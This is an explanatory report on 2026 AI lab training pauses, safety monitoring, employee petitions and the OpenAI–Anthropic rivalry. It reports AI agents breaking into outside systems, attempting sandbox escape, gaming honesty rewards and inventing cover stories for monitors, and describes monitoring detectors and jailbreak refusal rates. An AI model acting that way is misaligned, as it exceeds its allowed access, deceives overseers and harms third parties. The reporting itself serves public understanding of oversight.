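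No threshold seems to have required these wider pauses. OpenAI had never rated a model Critical before Astra. At the High level, its framework required safeguards only before release, and the break-in happened during testing. OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework." Its executives appear to have decided to pause because they saw that their research systems weren't secure enough. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically," according to Forlini, but in September it said the two-week pause followed that incident and was meant to harden its training systems.

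The pause was expensive, though nobody outside OpenAI knows how expensive. Experts told Forlini that the computing used to investigate the hack probably cost $4 million to $15 million. Stopping the training may have cost much more. OpenAI's expected spending on computing for 2026 averages about $1.9 billion every two weeks. If the pause had left 5% of that computing idle, it would have cost about $96 million, though OpenAI could presumably use some of the chips for other work.

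The new monitoring requires extra computing for as long as it is used. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it runs and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI put the extra computing at roughly 20% of that used for the inference it monitors, which is running the model rather than adjusting it. Training involves both, so the increase for a whole training run is smaller. If inference takes up half of a run's computing and OpenAI monitors all of it, the run needs about 10% more computing.

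OpenAI also wrote a small stopping rule into this system. If staff get an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, which executives find much easier to accept for a single task than for a whole model.

OpenAI resumed the largest run. It wrote on September 1 that it had restarted "the large frontier RL run that was previously paused" on August 28, once new safety and security requirements were in place. This is almost certainly the run it had described ten days earlier as planned and on hold. The evidence for the restart is OpenAI's own statement, which doesn't mention any outside check on the decision. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold.

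On August 18 OpenAI had said it wanted more evidence of alignment before going ahead with that run. It later published some encouraging results for Astra. One test, based on the Hugging Face incident, gave a model very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its normal safeguards, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. But OpenAI hadn't published a score that would allow the run to restart, so outsiders can't tell whether the results met a standard or executives judged them good enough. Cotra (2026) argues more generally in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to know whether a lab's training has made a model safer or only taught it to do well on the lab's tests.

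The decision to release Astra also needed judgment. The framework allows a company to release a Critical model once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI concluded that Astra's did. In tests of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. If each attempt were independent and refusal were the only defense, someone who tried ten times would succeed at least once with probability

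1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%.

OpenAI has other defenses, including separate detectors and closer monitoring of suspicious accounts, so the real chance should be lower. The 91.5% can look good or bad depending on those defenses, and the framework doesn't set a passing score.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra in September. The company planned to give a small group of testers access to the model's strongest cyber abilities first, then extend access to more people working on defense. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported a warning that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

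### Anthropic's pause, after saying it didn't need one

In mid-August Anthropic still maintained that it didn't need to pause. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low." Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company was not slowing development broadly.

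The report also disclosed an unreleased model, called Model 2, that was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks. Staff used both models heavily. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, and told Axios that it routinely trains experimental models it doesn't intend to sell. The disclosure counts in favor of version 3.0, because outsiders might never have learned about Model 2 without the report. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* says Anthropic also disclosed an episode in which unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources.

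On August 31, Anthropic announced that it had paused some training. Its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during external cybersecurity tests, in incidents reported on July 30 and August 4. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic had stopped using its higher-risk RL environments on unreleased models for several weeks. An RL environment is a set of scored tasks on which a model trains. The company had also paused cybersecurity tests while it improved their security. Most of the training had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk environments had not yet been reviewed.

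The two statements don't quite contradict each other, since Anthropic paused certain environments rather than all training. But OpenAI hadn't stopped all its training either. That month both companies were pausing the parts of their training that worried them most, even though they appeared to disagree about whether to pause.

The RSP doesn't seem to have led to Anthropic's pause. Anthropic removed the policy's references to cyber operations in version 3.0, and they had never been a formal category with a threshold. The policy covers the risk that a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, but Anthropic rated that risk "low." Its staff had found flaws in their training and testing and decided to fix them.

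Anthropic had made similar decisions before. In February it threw out three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began leaving notes for an imaginary reviewer and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments.

A later Anthropic experiment suggests it was sensible to stop using these environments. Researchers trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other companies' systems. The same model before this training, and several models already on sale, didn't misbehave to the same degree. Anthropic added that cheating in training isn't the only cause of misalignment.

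Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, thought both companies' pauses were a good first step. He told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, that he wanted predictable, verifiable slowing across the industry, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down." Discretion let executives respond that summer to problems that nobody had thought to write into a policy, but it also left them just as free to continue.

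### What an outside reviewer could check

In its August report, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities they could hide, that known misbehavior was unlikely to do great harm, and that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely. Even if it was wrong about the models' intentions, it thought its monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. It also listed ways the argument could fail, such as models recognizing tests more often than the company believed.

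METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, called its case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment," and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. This is fairly weak reassurance for a company training stronger models, because an argument based on limited ability gets weaker as the models improve.

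The review was also limited, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and Anthropic could have blocked publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. Examples found only in the internal version made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside. Someone who read only the public report would probably have judged the company too favorably.

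In November METR published a review of the report's section on automated research, with much more access to Anthropic's private data than it had when reviewing the equivalent section of the February report. METR (2026) had issued two versions of the earlier review because Anthropic was revising its report. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

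Anthropic admitted in August that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities," and that it was less confident in its assessment than before. OpenAI had a similar problem when Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench. A threshold depends on a test that can still distinguish between models, and when the test no longer can, people have to rely on judgment.

If METR's suspicion is right and the threshold was the one that makes a model "highly capable," version 3.0 still wouldn't have required Anthropic to stop. Anthropic had promised to delay only if it had a clear lead or if all its serious competitors had the danger under control. Neither condition held in mid-July. OpenAI was weeks from finding that Astra might be Critical, and its agents were breaking into other companies' systems that month. Crossing the threshold would have committed Anthropic to more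 security research, more logging and perhaps an outside review, while the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to keep training.

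## Staff pressure to slow down in 2026

Executives ordered the pauses of summer 2026 and could end them when they chose. Some of their researchers wanted a slowdown that didn't depend on one company's judgment. In 2024, most people who criticized the labs had either resigned first or stayed anonymous, as nearly half the signers of the "right to warn" letter did. In 2026, researchers were calling for slower development under their own names while still employed, and some of their bosses agreed.

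### Why executives listened

The best AI researchers are very hard to replace. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that pay for the most sought-after reached hundreds of millions of dollars as companies competed to hire them in 2025. They also got good vesting terms for their shares and wide freedom to post their opinions on X. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives have to put safety first and embrace regulation to keep such people.

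A researcher with several job offers doesn't need to threaten to resign, because managers already know the researcher could leave. Hirschman thought that voice, meaning efforts to change an organization from within, worked better when people could credibly leave. Researchers who already own their shares also lose less by leaving than OpenAI's staff might have lost under the exit agreements the company dropped in 2024.

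Dario Amodei uses hiring to put pressure on Anthropic's rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. "Almost without fail," he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. He has an incentive to tell this story, but it agrees with what the OpenAI investor said.

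Researchers whose work makes models more capable are often the best placed to demand a slowdown, because a lab makes slower progress when it loses a top specialist in training models. It may not slow down at all if a safety researcher leaves.

### What the petition asked for

On July 28, 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier." They wrote that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that there was a real risk that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it. Each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. The signers asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to pace automated AI development.

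The 2026 signers didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause." By contrast, the open letter of March 2023, whose first signers included Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, came mainly from outside the labs and demanded an immediate pause of at least six months in training models stronger than GPT-4, as Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023) reported.

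A copy of the list saved on the first day by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones. The total reached 1,224 by the next day and later 1,324, according to Willison. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reproduced this count from the first evening, which uses LinkedIn for the size of each workforce:

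| Company | Signers | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The shares are low partly because the workforce figures include people who don't do research. Support was much stronger among senior leaders. The signers included Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google DeepMind. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* also names Ilya Sutskever as a signer. Mowshowitz noticed that SpaceX, which owns xAI, was missing.

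Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. Anthropic said its own research pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI was more tentative, writing that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, as The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks* reported. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, according to Axios.

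Employees usually petition their managers, but these employees petitioned the government with their managers' approval. Signing therefore took less courage than signing the 2024 letter had. The number of signatures shows that many people who build these systems expected trouble, but not how many disagreed with their employers. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, making the obvious objection: "It is their company. They could just stop." The signers would answer that a company that stopped alone would only fall behind. That answer is more convincing from a researcher than from a chief executive, who can at least slow the company down a little and see what happens.

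The wording allowed people with different aims to sign. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. A colleague who posts as viemccoy was "not in favor of stopping." Geoff Penington, also at OpenAI, wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, but now rather wished they were harder to find.

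Mowshowitz admired the wording for this reason, but Nate Soares of MIRI thought it was too soft. He pointed out that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, somebody would close it. The bridge's engineers would look bad if they began a joint statement by praising the better commutes it could bring. He also doubted that the petition's "security measures" would be much use against an AI that could improve itself. His criticism describes the text fairly, though a statement he liked would probably have had far fewer signers from inside the labs.

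### September

Pachocki, who directs OpenAI's research, wrote in a September 6 essay, "An Alien Mind," that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). His position made this close to an official admission, but "much longer" doesn't specify when labs would need to slow down. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three days earlier, and on the day of the essay it announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern."

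By late November Pachocki had also proposed industry-wide limits on AI development. Altman called the proposal "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile," Mills reported. OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text. Amodei credited OpenAI for this measure, according to Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Companies need a common measure of speed to agree to slow down by a given amount, but perplexity may miss much of what a model gains from reinforcement learning.

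On September 8, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in a post on X. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and accused both of racing to superintelligence and "gambling with our lives."

Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon's argument was narrower than those lines suggest. Coxon thought the labs' safety work was inadequate under so much competitive pressure, but he didn't call it fake. He thought that researchers who saw the danger carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped, and that private companies shouldn't make this decision alone. Unlike Amodei in 2020 or Jan Leike in 2024, he left the industry altogether, so no competitor gained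 his skills.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger wrote, putting the chance above 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but said it had no plan yet to align superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. His estimate is a guess, since nobody can reliably calculate the probability. His statement about the missing plan is stronger evidence because making that plan is his job.

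Several other Anthropic employees endorsed Coxon's concerns. Coxon and Hubinger seem to have agreed about most of the facts but disagreed about whether to stay. By staying, Hubinger could still influence Anthropic's models, but he was also helping a company he thought might be building something lethal.

### Amodei's plan

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for the industry to improve AI more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that in the Hugging Face break-in, a swarm of agents had attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

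He had seen little point in the pause proposed in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. By 2026, he thought that researchers could learn a great deal from current models and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. His argument about timing is reasonable, but he spent the years in between building those stronger models.

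Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments needn't take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
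3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that everyone complies.

Anthropic committed itself only to letting evaluators in. This is useful because other companies won't trust a promise to slow down that nobody can check, but it doesn't itself slow anything down.

Altman and Musk backed the essay. According to Parekh, so did Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella, but Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, did not. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) noted that it was unclear how far the companies would go. The Financial Times interviewed more than 20 researchers, investors, academics and policy specialists, and many thought rapid progress and competition were making companies more likely to cut safety work short, according to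 *AI越强，OpenAI和Anthropic为什么反而想踩刹车？* (2026), from the Chinese site 凤凰网. So the executives endorsed a slowdown in principle while the pressures against it continued.

### The case against slowing down

Mark Zuckerberg disagreed with his own chief scientist. He complained that other labs' talk about AI was "filled with doom," and argued that superintelligence shouldn't be "restricted to a few institutions," according to Semafor. He has a point about concentrated power, since a slowdown could leave the strongest models with the companies that already have them. But his argument is about who should have the technology, and doesn't address the concern in the petition that nobody might be able to control it.

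The US administration objected mainly because of China. On the day Coxon resigned, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause because the Chinese won't pause." President Trump called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's science and technology council, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex."

Bessent's objection is strong against an American pause that China doesn't join, but weaker against the petition, whose signers wanted an international effort because they shared his fear of slowing down alone. The government had itself held back American models that summer. Nolan reports that Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full launch of GPT-5.6. Later in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China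 for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised.

Other critics suspected that the warnings served the labs. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the Tech Policy Press writer Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives made AI more dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares. A leading company has an interest in rules that keep its rivals behind it. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, found similar doubts among analysts and former government evaluators. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of extinction distracted from present harms, such as the use of AI in war.

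Anthropic answered that it had called for regulation for several years. OpenAI pointed to its recent training pause. New York legislator Alex Bores was more skeptical of OpenAI, noting that it had worked to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts.

The suspicion applies better to executives than to their staff. Coxon gave up his job, and Hubinger wrote that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence, which did little to help the company's share sale. But executives can use a sincere warning for commercial purposes. According to the Associated Press, the companies used Coxon's post to present themselves as cautious market leaders, although he had wanted a pause.

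### Dismissals, and models nobody dares release

On October 1, OpenAI dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. It said they had broken the "deep level of trust" needed to keep its systems safe. Curi took this as a signal that OpenAI would tolerate only limited dissent. She doesn't describe the information or say whether the three had criticized the company, so the dismissals could have been retaliation or an ordinary response to a leak. Either way, they were likely to make other employees more careful about what they told outsiders.

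In November the debate shifted to unreleased models. Mills's sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, said Anthropic and OpenAI had struggled to make much stronger systems safe enough to release. They gave two main technical reasons. Reinforcement learning was making models better at cheating for rewards, including by getting around safeguards. Models were also showing less of their reasoning, and some had invented cover stories to satisfy the people monitoring them. One researcher expected that models smarter than people would "be able to trick us successfully," at which point many existing safety methods would stop working.

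Employees were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use or stop training them. One proposal would keep the strongest models inside the labs and give customers only specific products built with them. This would make it harder for criminals to misuse a model, but it would do little about a model that deceives its own developers, and customers and outside researchers would have less chance to notice problems. The labs' employees would be among the few people able to warn anyone, and several had already told Mills they thought executives were out of touch with how severe the risks were.

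OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic told Mills that its responsibility began in training, that "the hardest safety work is still ahead," and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It also mentioned a delay in pretraining a recent model, and Amodei soon explained the delay.

### Fourteen days

On November 30, Amodei published his second essay on pacing, proposing a law for companies at or near the frontier. As Parekh describes it, the law would require labs to assess a model's risks whenever they began training it or using it internally, and to admit embedded evaluators. The government or licensed testers could block a model's release or its training inside the company. Labs would also have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and could not train or deploy models past certain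 thresholds unless safety and security had kept up.

Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted 14 days (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). During those two weeks, staff can use the new model for safety and security work but not for research on making future models more capable. Amodei called the rule an experiment and said Anthropic might lengthen the wait.

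The mathematician Olle Häggström, who had wanted the labs to stop altogether, responded to the 14-day wait in Anthropic's rule by writing "14 days!" In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposed for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI could fully improve itself. If every wait delayed the next model by its full length, Anthropic's rule would add 6 × 14 = 84 days. The wait Amodei recommended would add 360 to 540 days, close to the year or two he had said could make a large difference. The real delays would be shorter in both cases because researchers could keep working with older models.

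Anthropic's other, larger step was to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model against theft and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling the delay "very substantial," because the leading American labs are seldom more than a few months ahead of one another. He said no incident had caused it. If so, it differs from Anthropic's summer pause, which followed its models' unauthorized access to real systems.

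Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better tools for detecting misuse. It was moving more than 100 additional technical staff to alignment and security, including several of its most senior capabilities researchers. That is under 2% of the workforce on the LinkedIn count, but senior researchers matter more than their share of the headcount. Investors didn't seem to mind, as Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, though one morning's price is weak evidence.

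Amodei still rejected a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable," because authoritarian states might build AI first and because he thought people could build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He didn't explain in that passage what evidence would persuade the company, and Hubinger's admission in September evidently hadn't persuaded it.

### What changed and what didn't

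Staff pressure had its clearest effects on politics. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, canceled a further $25 million donation to a political group that promotes AI, which some researchers had publicly criticized. OpenAI also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, an independent auditing bill in California. Employees told Curi they had helped bring about the change. An OpenAI spokesperson acknowledged "a lot of debate" inside the company but said its positions depended mainly on what it was seeing in its own technology.

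Both explanations are probably partly right. Executives were also responding to a public backlash against AI, and companies that expect regulation have reason to help write it. Still, one source close to the administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI in Washington, and people who resent the researchers' influence have little reason to invent it. A White House official, however, called the company an incredible partner.

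In October Anthropic also agreed to let METR, an outside evaluator, assess its models and safety practices from inside the company. The voluntary accord that leading labs signed with the White House in September recommends similar steps for the industry. METR soon found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, close to the threshold for automated research in Anthropic's own policy. It is hard to tell how much staff pressure contributed to METR's access, because Amodei had signed the petition and wanted evaluators himself.

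By early December, no public agreement bound the labs to slow down together, and the international tools the petition asked for didn't exist. OpenAI said it had talked to Anthropic and Google about pausing, but none of the three stopped developing frontier models. Executives still decided when to train, wait and resume.

Restricting one model may not reduce a lab's total work by much. In the week after OpenAI restricted Astra in August, computing for models of that class fell by 59.2%, according to OpenAI figures reported by 凤凰网. Computing for its other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the reduction. These figures imply that OpenAI's total computing across both groups fell by only about 2%.

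## Whether the splits sped up or slowed down AI development

When OpenAI restricted Astra, its other models used most of the computing this freed. Rival labs may likewise do more when cautious people leave a lab or persuade it to wait. Many critics go further and say that each cautious departure has produced another competitor and a faster race. In *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, Murgia (2026) blamed the split between OpenAI and Anthropic for a race toward ever more powerful models.

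A split can speed up AI development by adding a lab, which attracts money that the old lab might never have received. People who move take their know-how with them, and each lab may rush its releases to keep up with the other. But a split can also slow development, because the old lab loses staff and the two labs compete for scarce researchers and chips. The new lab may also invent safety methods that others copy, or support laws that slow everyone down.

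### Where the cautious people went

| Who left | Where they went | Did this create a competitor? |
|---|---|---|
| Timnit Gebru, Google, 2020 | A research nonprofit | No |
| The Amodeis and colleagues, OpenAI, 2020–21 | Anthropic | Yes, a frontier lab |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, 2024 | Anthropic | No, but it strengthened one |
| Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI, 2024 | Safe Superintelligence | Yes, though it sells nothing yet |
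| Daniel Kokotajlo and Miles Brundage, OpenAI, 2024 | Nonprofits | No |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, 2026 | Out of the industry | No |

The claim that cautious researchers sped up AI development by leaving to found competitors is wrong as a general rule. People who wanted to move faster also founded companies, including Character.AI and Mechanize, so new competitors would have appeared even if every cautious researcher had stayed. The claim is more plausible for Anthropic, the only frontier lab founded by people who left another lab out of caution.

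### Release dates set by a rival

Reuters suggested in a June 2026 account of the two companies that without their rivalry the generative AI boom "might not have arrived so quickly." The best evidence for this is the date of ChatGPT's release. OpenAI had earlier considered a March 2023 launch tied to GPT-4, according to four people cited in the version Daily Sabah published, and GPT-4 came out on March 14. If OpenAI would otherwise have kept to that plan, the rivalry brought ChatGPT forward by 104 days.

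That change is fairly small to support such a large claim. Four insiders' accounts are good evidence of what Altman ordered, but not of what the rest of the industry would have done that winter. The later launch would also have given the public a chatbot running on GPT-4 from the start, leaving people less time to get used to a weaker one.

Anthropic and OpenAI later copied what worked for each other. Around late 2024, after seeing OpenAI's early success with reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, Dario Amodei moved Anthropic researchers onto them. A year later, Anthropic released a powerful update to its programming tool, Claude Code, and OpenAI put more resources into its own, Codex. This probably sped up progress on reasoning models and coding tools, but it took some effort away from other research.

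In February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in the same week, which Fortune (2026) called "dueling releases." Labs spend months preparing a model, so one company may have moved its launch by a few days without training its model any faster.

The rivalry also affected how the two companies raised money. Anthropic announced on June 1 that it had filed confidentially to go public, and OpenAI followed a week later. Altman had clashed with his finance chief, Sarah Friar, over whether OpenAI could be ready in time. Daily Sabah reports that he told her to figure it out or hire bankers and lawyers who could. In public, he said he didn't want to rush.

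Anthropic gave Google and Amazon a large independent lab to invest in when Microsoft was already backing OpenAI. Some of the money Anthropic raised would otherwise have gone to OpenAI or to the investors' own labs, and some might not have gone into AI at all. Nobody knows the proportions. It is clearer that Anthropic became large enough for OpenAI to worry about. OpenAI had roughly three times Anthropic's revenue as recently as 2025, but by early March 2026 its annualized revenue was $25 billion against Anthropic's $19 billion, according to *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* (Goldman, 2026).

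### The case that Anthropic's founders accelerated the field

The strongest case against the founders begins with their work at OpenAI. The journalist Karen Hao reports in her history of the company that after GPT-2, Amodei wanted OpenAI to train a much larger language model as fast as possible but not release it immediately, so that it could use its lead to make the model safe. Some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually. Amodei insisted on using all 10,000 chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, when most researchers considered a few dozen chips a lot. The resulting model, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2.

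In January 2020, Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown, all later founders of Anthropic, published a paper on scaling laws with several colleagues. They measured how a language model's performance improves with its size, the amount of training data and the computing used to train it. Any rival could then use the results to estimate what it would gain by spending more. Amodei and Brown had also worked with Paul Christiano and Jan Leike on training from human feedback, a safety technique that later helped make ChatGPT useful enough to sell.

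GPT-3's results then led other labs to put more effort into language models. Geoffrey Irving, who had moved from OpenAI's safety group to DeepMind in 2019, had already circulated a memo there in favor of scaling, and DeepMind gave the work more resources after GPT-3. On this view, people who worried about AI worked out how to scale it, made their findings public, and then founded Anthropic, which worried OpenAI enough that it released ChatGPT.

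Much of this argument is persuasive, but most of the events it cites happened before the split. If the founders had stayed, they would presumably have kept scaling at OpenAI with Microsoft's money. Their work on GPT-3 is a reason to doubt their judgment about speed, but only the last step of the argument is about their leaving.

Defenders of Anthropic's founders can argue that scaling would have continued without them. Google's researchers published the transformer design in 2017, and Google had LaMDA before Anthropic trained the first Claude. Sutskever, Brockman and Altman had backed GPT-3, and Alec Radford, who started the GPT series, stayed at OpenAI. The founders also held Claude back when they could have released it first. According to Rajiv Singh, they have told investors they are prepared to make that decision again.

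Hao doesn't accept that the boom was inevitable. After GPT-3, Jeff Dean urged Google to pool its computing power for one giant model, but its leaders didn't agree until ChatGPT alarmed them. A Chinese AI researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised $1 billion for the technology without explaining exactly what it would be good for. This evidence makes it hard to believe that large language models would have arrived as soon without OpenAI. But it doesn't show that Anthropic was also necessary, since OpenAI already had the money, the method and a chatbot in development.

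The departure of nearly a dozen people who knew the work well may even have slowed OpenAI down for a while. OpenAI took 16 months to get from announcing GPT-2 to offering GPT-3 to customers, and another 26 months to finish training GPT-4, though a larger model would have taken longer anyway.

### A comparison nobody can make

Measuring the effect of the split requires knowing what Anthropic's founders would have done otherwise. If they had stayed at OpenAI, it would have had a stronger team and less reason to hurry. If they had left AI altogether, OpenAI would have lost them without gaining a rival. They might also have started a nonprofit that studied other people's models. Each alternative gives a different answer, and none can be observed. Even OpenAI's plan to launch in March 2023 is imperfect evidence, because OpenAI made it when Anthropic already existed.

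A simple formula shows why ChatGPT's release date can't settle the matter. Suppose the split moved the boom forward by *d* months and then changed the rate of progress by a fraction *r*. After *T* months, AI would be ahead of where it would otherwise have been by

d + rT

months of progress at the old rate. Take *d* as 3.5 and *T* as 48, the number of months from ChatGPT's release to the end of November 2026. If competition made progress 10% faster, the total is 3.5 + 4.8 = 8.3 months. But if dividing the researchers and chips between two companies made progress 10% slower, the total is 3.5 − 4.8 = −1.3 months, and the split slowed AI down despite the earlier launch. The 10% is invented, and nobody has measured the real figure. More competition and more money probably make it positive, though that is a judgment about incentives and not a measurement.

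The labs' deliberate delays have been smaller than this uncertainty. Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model is less than half of the 104 days by which the rivalry may have brought ChatGPT forward, and it applies to only one lab.

### Safety practices that spread and then weakened

Anthropic's founders hoped to influence other labs by example, and for a time they did. Other companies adopted policies like its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models. After Amodei's angry message to staff about OpenAI's Pentagon deal leaked in March 2026, Goldman questioned how much more cooperation to expect.

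By then, companies were weakening the central promises of those policies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached a dangerous threshold. Some now make their response depend on what competitors do. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board."

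The 2026 revision of Anthropic's policy was only partly to blame for the labs' retreat, since both OpenAI and Anthropic had already written exceptions for competitors into their policies. The labs seem to have been responding to the same pressure, and some may have found it easier to retreat because others had.

Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the index, using evidence up to June 3. The top grade is worth 4.3 points.

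| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 |
| xAI | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 |
| Mistral | 0.33 |

Anthropic's lead is some evidence that its founders built a more careful company than the one they left. There is less evidence that they led the others to become more careful. Of the eight companies also in the previous edition, from winter 2025, only Meta improved its letter grade, while four got lower grades and three stayed the same. Two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, may account for part of the decline.

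The index has other limits. The experts relied mostly on public documents and on surveys that only five companies answered, and they couldn't check what the companies told them. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI risk, and so do some of the experts, including David Krueger. The index also doesn't measure speed, so a lab could improve its grade with better policies while training models faster.

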